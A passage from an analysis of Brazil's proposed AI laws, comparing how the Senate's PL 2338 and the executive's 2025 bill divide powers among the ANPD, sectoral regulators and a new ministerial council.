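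In April 2024, the public-law researchers at FGV proposed a stronger mechanism, which Palma includes among her suggestions. An authority that believed a rule intruded on its powers could appeal, which would suspend the rule. The ANPD could appeal against sectoral rules that contradicted its general rules or broke a regulatory agreement. Sectoral authorities could appeal against ANPD rules that were not general, harmed their sector or created excessive bureaucracy. If the issuing authority rejected the appeal, the dispute could go to one of two chambers of the Attorney General's Office, one for mediation within the federal administration and one for legal certainty in business.

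The Mediation Law already sends such disputes to the Attorney General's Office, so the main change is the suspension. People would lose protection while the dispute lasted, as they would under the suspensive appeals that Palma proposes for companies. The grounds for sectoral appeals are also broad. Most rules impose some cost on a sector, so if cost alone were enough for an appeal, a sectoral authority could delay almost any general rule it disliked. The chambers would also give an executive office more influence over agencies that the law is meant to keep independent.

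Data Privacy Brasil proposes to prevent one conflict by removing the sectoral authorities' power to set the rules on impact-assessment procedure and requiring the ANPD to issue general criteria as a priority. Sectoral authorities could regulate specific aspects only afterwards. The organisation argues that enforcement would otherwise start at different times in different sectors, so companies under slow regulators would escape the duty for longer.

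This would settle update intervals, but every sector would have to wait for the ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil would reduce that risk by writing a minimum method into the law, with stages for preparing, identifying risks, mitigating them and monitoring the results. It would also give the ANPD a general power to keep the SIA's rules consistent. That power could resolve many more conflicts, but it would bring the ANPD close to the hierarchical position that the definition of the SIA rules out.

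Steibel (2025) proposes the opposite solution in *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas*, a presentation to the Chamber's AI committee. A new paragraph in article 1 would give sectoral authorities precedence in their own sectors, within their legal powers. Article 16 already gives them precedence on technical aspects, but the new paragraph would extend it to the whole law. In the bank case, the Central Bank's instructions about the loan system would prevail, while the ANPD could still act on the leak under the LGPD.

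This is the simplest remedy and needs no new procedure. But sectoral authorities could set aside the ANPD's general rules, and a person might then have less time to contest a decision by a bank than one by a hospital. Steibel names fragmentation between sectors as one of the bill's problems, and the clause could make it worse. The clause would also leave disputes between two sectoral authorities unresolved. If a telephone company ran a payment service, Anatel and the Central Bank could each claim the final decision.

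## What the regulators said, and how the executive's bill redraws the division

Most of the regulators' comments concern drafts that predate the Senate text. The ANPD and Anatel gave evidence on the original bill in October 2023. In May 2024 the ANPD and Cade (the competition authority) proposed amendments to the draft of 24 April, which still let the executive choose the coordinator.

### The ANPD's case for coordinating

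Miriam Wimmer, a director of the ANPD, presented its case to the Senate committee on 24 October 2023. According to Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she pointed to features the bill shared with the LGPD, such as impact assessments, incident reports and the right to a review of automated decisions. The ANPD already applied one general law in sectors that had their own regulators, and Wimmer thought the same arrangement could work for AI. Sectoral bodies would write rules for their markets, and a central authority would interpret the law. She also wanted a standing forum of regulators and a consultative council for society, and she favored leaving AI policy to the executive. She acknowledged that the ANPD would first need the same independence as the regulatory agencies.

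The ANPD's amendments to the April draft were more ambitious. ANPD (2024) asked for:

- the sole power to impose the law's penalties;
- precedence over other public bodies' related powers where AI systems were concerned;
- the final administrative decision on what the law means;
- the power to list which uses are high-risk, in collaboration with the other regulators.

The ANPD would have had to consult the sectoral regulators before making rules for their sectors or imposing the most severe penalties, such as suspending a system. Under this version, only the ANPD could have fined a bank for breaking the AI law, and it could have done so without consulting the Central Bank. The ANPD argued that a single interpreter would give companies legal certainty and keep people's rights the same across sectors.

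The ANPD also wanted to delete the clause that became article 47, on its residual role. It objected to the term "full" power, because regulators would have to work out where full power ended and partial power began. With authority to write regulations for the whole law and punish every infringement, it would hardly have needed a residual role. It also opposed exempting industries with a self-regulatory body, an exemption Palma later wanted to restore.

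The Senate made the ANPD the coordinator but let the sectoral authorities punish companies and draw up the high-risk lists. The ANPD's argument for uniformity is convincing for rules on rights, such as the deadline for an explanation. But giving the ANPD the final decision on how to interpret the law would also have let it settle technical disputes, since many of these depend on what a word in the law means.

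### Anatel and Cade

Abraão Balbino e Silva, Anatel's executive superintendent, represented the agency's president at the October 2023 hearing. In the Senado Federal transcript, he neither claims the coordinator's role for Anatel nor opposes the ANPD. He wanted a law of principles and transparency rules, and thought existing bodies already had the powers to deal with the risks. He warned that a regulator takes years to mature, so a rule might not work until five or ten years after Congress passed it. He also thought it was too early to decide who would certify AI systems, because no one yet knew which systems needed certification.

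Anatel had the stronger case on maturity, since it was 25 years old when the ANPD was about three. But its experience was in regulating telecommunications, which would not help it judge a hospital's diagnostic software.

In 2025, the Chamber's hearings had still not settled whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, according to *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025). *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025) reports that the telecommunications companies' association asked deputies at a hearing on 16 September 2025 to exempt the whole sector from the law. If the deputies agreed, Anatel would have very little to supervise under the law.

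Cade did not seek the coordinating role. Cade (2024) was concerned that pricing algorithms could help companies keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and that dominant platforms could use AI to favour their own services. It proposed joint investigations, partly to stop regulators from issuing contradictory orders. It also asked for regulators to send it any information relevant to competition law, and for access to the training data of high-risk systems when investigating an infringement.

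The Agencies Law already requires regulatory agencies to tell Cade immediately about possible infringements, and Cade wanted a similar duty for every member of the SIA. It cited the European Union's AI Act as a model, although the passage it quoted requires only annual reports. Article 52 of the Senate text includes the duty to inform Cade and gives Cade access to data, and the executive's bill repeats both provisions. The executive's bill leaves out Cade's proposal to give all the regulators remote access to training data and relies on audits instead.

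### The Central Bank, Anvisa and Aneel

None of these three regulators spoke at the October 2023 hearing, and none appears to have published proposals on how to divide the powers, though their officials may have commented elsewhere. Rodrigues and colleagues record that 57.1% of speakers at the Chamber's hearing on governance on 6 August 2025 were from government. A request for another hearing that year listed the Central Bank among the bodies to invite, but this does not show the bank's view of the bill.

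Renan Gaya, of the federal management ministry, suggested at the September hearing that the ANPD define which services are "essential" if no specific law does. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, the ANPD would have to consult the sectoral authorities first. It could then decide whether credit is an essential service, and so whether banks' credit models are high-risk. Under the Senate text, the Central Bank would make that decision.

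### Should a data protection agency coordinate?

Dora Kaufman, who researches the social effects of AI, argued against the ANPD at the same hearing, saying that its expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. She also doubted that the ANPD or any other central agency could know enough about so many sectors, as Carneiro and Fernandes report.

Kaufman would give the sectoral agencies the final decision in their own markets. New departments within ministries would regulate industries that have no agency. The SIA's members would elect one member as coordinator for two years, only to harmonise rules and share good practice.

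Kaufman may be right about AI as a whole. A factory can use AI to find faulty parts, and a power company can use it to forecast demand, without using personal data. But most of the bill's duties apply to high-risk systems, and many of these process personal data because they select students, rank job candidates or help diagnose patients. The safety systems of water and electricity networks are exceptions. Wimmer told senators in 2023 that the settings with the greatest risks to individuals were also those that used personal data intensively.

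This weakens Kaufman's objection but does not prove that the ANPD has the right expertise. A diagnostic program uses patients' data, but whether it misses tumours is a medical question. The ANPD's mandate is also narrower than the bill's aims. An employer's scheduling system could handle workers' data lawfully and still assign them dangerously long shifts.

The ANPD's main advantage is its reach across industries and much of the public sector. In its 2024 proposals, the ANPD noted that the coordinator would have to regulate public bodies too, and would need independence from the government to do so. Kaufman's ministries would lack that independence, because the president can dismiss a minister at any time. A ministry could also end up supervising AI that it uses itself. Two ministries might also claim the same system. For example, a retailer's recruitment tool could fall under the labour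 ministry or the ministry of industry and commerce.

Rotation would make it harder for one agency to gradually gain power over the others. But two years is a short time to learn the role, consult the public and harmonise the rules of a dozen regulators. Kaufman's coordinator would also have no power to write general rules, so nobody could set a common minimum if banks had longer than hospitals to explain a decision. A compromise would be to rotate only the chair of the regulators' council and leave the general rules to the ANPD.

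### Why the executive sent its own bill

The executive sent its bill to Congress with a presidential message of 8 December 2025. Marques Junior (2025) reproduced the bill and its explanatory memorandum when he asked the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers to study them. In the memorandum, three ministers wrote that the state had to both promote AI and prevent harm, and that this required coordination among its bodies. They noted the progress of PL 2338 and said that it was necessary and timely for the executive to propose its own organisation.

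The executive also had a constitutional reason to act. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create federal administrative bodies, and the Supreme Court has also applied this rule to bills that give such bodies new duties. PL 2338 came from a senator, yet it creates the Cria and gives the ANPD extensive new work. The court has held that the president's signature does not cure this defect. The ANPD had the same problem in 2018, when President Michel Temer vetoed the articles of the LGPD that created it and then established it through a provisional measure.

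The ministers did not mention this rule in the memorandum, but their remark about the executive taking the initiative is consistent with it, as is the bill's content, which is mainly about institutions and public policy. One purpose of the bill was therefore probably to cure the defect. That purpose does not explain why the executive changed the design, since the president could have proposed the Senate's version of the SIA unchanged.

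The executive's bill could not work well alone. It repeatedly refers to the rights and duties "in this Law", but it contains no list of high-risk uses, no rights for affected people and no schedule of penalties. If deputies copied its articles into PL 2338, an opponent could still argue in court that the law had begun in the Senate. Two linked laws would be safer, but Congress would then have to remove the Senate's version of the SIA from PL 2338. Otherwise, the two laws would set up the same system in different ways.

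### What the executive's bill would change

| Subject | Senate text | Executive's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the SIA | The ANPD coordinates, with no body above it | The CBIA: the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD (art. 1) |
| Cria | Council for regulatory cooperation, which the ANPD coordinates | Consultative committee of civil society and business (art. 1) |
| Choice of sectoral authorities | Act of the federal executive | Act of the federal executive (art. 1, §2) |
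| Residual regulator | Economic activities without a sectoral regulator (art. 47) | Economic and social activities without one (art. 6) |
| Reclassifying a system | The ANPD, "in collaboration" (art. 12) | Sectoral authorities, and the ANPD as residual regulator (art. 8) |
| Consultation on the ANPD's general rules | "In collaboration" on some subjects, without a definition | Non-binding consultation on all of them (art. 5, §2) |

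The largest change is the Brazilian Council for AI (CBIA), which would take over part of the ANPD's role by setting guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities' powers. The ANPD would keep its power to issue general rules and sign regulatory agreements, but the bill no longer describes it as the SIA's coordinator. The ANPD's head could have one of the council's six seats, and no other regulator would have one. The bill also omits the Senate's statement that there is no hierarchical subordination within the SIA.

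The new Cria would give companies and affected people a formal voice, but the regulators would lose their standing forum. Wimmer asked for both a forum and a consultative council in 2023, but the executive's bill provides only consultative committees. Congress would need to amend article 25 of the Senate text, which requires the ANPD to base its criteria for impact assessments on the Cria's guidelines. Otherwise, companies that use AI would help write the guidelines for their own assessments.

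The executive's bill would close a possible gap by adding "social" activities to the ANPD's residual role. A charity that uses AI to choose who receives food parcels might argue that this is not an economic activity, so article 47 of the Senate text does not apply. The ANPD could supervise the charity under the executive's bill.

The new rule on reclassification would remove one of the overlaps in the Senate text. If Aneel decided that demand forecasting was not high-risk, the ANPD could no longer reclassify power companies' systems one by one. The ANPD would also lose its power to order audits in sectors that have a regulator. Companies would face fewer conflicting decisions, but people would have less protection if their sector's regulator was lenient. The CBIA could require Aneel to reconsider its list, but not to change it.

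Impact assessments would cause fewer conflicts too. Only the sectoral authorities would decide how often assessments must be updated in their own markets, although they and the ANPD would both still regulate the procedure. General-purpose AI could cause new conflicts, because any sectoral authority could designate a model as having "material relevance". The bill does not define this term or specify the designation's consequences, so the Central Bank and Anatel might treat the same model differently.

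Under the executive's bill, the ANPD would have to ask the other members for comments on a proposed rule but would not have to follow them, which is roughly how Palma read "in collaboration". It would also have to publish its analysis of the comments with the study of the rule's likely effects, so companies and courts could see whether it had answered an objection from a regulator such as Anvisa. Sectoral authorities would have to consult the other members only before adding a high-risk use, not before issuing their other rules.

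### Ministers' guidelines and the agencies' autonomy

The bill is inconsistent about how far the CBIA's guidelines bind regulators:

- Under article 2, the CBIA approves strategic guidelines for regulating AI "to be implemented" by the ANPD and the sectoral authorities.
- Under article 8, the authorities need only consider the CBIA's guidance when they regulate and punish.
- Under article 9, they must observe its guidelines when they decide which duties to relax or waive.

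Article 2 protects other bodies' powers when the CBIA approves general AI policies, but not when it approves guidelines on regulation. The CBIA must consult the SIA's members before approving either, but their comments are not binding.

Brazilian agencies already work under government guidelines. Aneel's founding law requires it to implement the federal government's electricity policies, and Anatel has a similar duty in telecommunications. A guideline to encourage AI that prevents power cuts would fit this practice, but one that exempted a particular type of grid software would not, because it would make a regulatory decision for Aneel.

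The Agencies Law protects the agencies' autonomy, but it is an ordinary law, so a later ordinary law could narrow that protection. Since the executive's bill does not expressly do so, a court would probably try to reconcile the two by letting ministers set general aims and leaving individual decisions to the agencies. The ANPD, now also an agency, could argue for the same reading.

A council of ministers can be defended on democratic grounds. Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's national mint, told senators in 2023 that coordination is a task for the government and Congress, not for a regulator's technical staff, according to the Senado Federal transcript. This argument is persuasive for political choices, such as how much public money to spend on retraining workers, but less persuasive for waiving legal duties, because the government uses AI too. Gaya told deputies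 that 42 public bodies were already running 117 AI tools, as Carneiro and Fernandes report. Ministers could therefore influence how strictly the ANPD treats systems in their own ministries.

### Whether an ordinary law can bind the Central Bank

A complementary law grants the Central Bank its autonomy, and the Constitution requires the financial system to be regulated by laws of that kind. The executive's bill is an ordinary bill, so it cannot remove or weaken that autonomy.

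Congress has nevertheless used ordinary laws to change the Central Bank's work. A 2013 law gave it power over payment institutions, and a 2017 law reformed how it punishes banks. The LGPD, another ordinary law, applies to banks as well as other companies. An ordinary law could therefore probably have the Central Bank supervise AI in banks, but could not make it follow ministers' orders on how to regulate the financial system.

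Ministers already have some influence over banking rules, because the finance and planning ministers sit with the Central Bank's president on the National Monetary Council. But that council's powers come from a 1964 law that now has the status of a complementary law. The CBIA's powers would have no such basis, and the Central Bank would have no vote in it.

Suppose the CBIA adopted a guideline exempting small lenders from assessing the impact of their credit models. If the Central Bank thought unchecked models could lead to heavy losses, it would have good grounds to treat the guideline as advice. It would have weaker grounds to do so with a guideline on how lenders explain loan refusals, because that concerns borrowers' rights more than the stability of banks. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating that the CBIA's guidelines do not bind the Central Bank.

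### The bill's progress

The executive's bill arrived late in the Chamber's original timetable. Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) set a deadline of 25 November 2025 for the report on PL 2338 and planned a committee vote for November or December. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

None of the regulators appears to have published a formal response to the executive's bill. Marques Junior responded within four days, noting that the bill altered the provisions of PL 2338 and asking for a legal opinion. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, has not yet said in a report which version of the SIA he would adopt.
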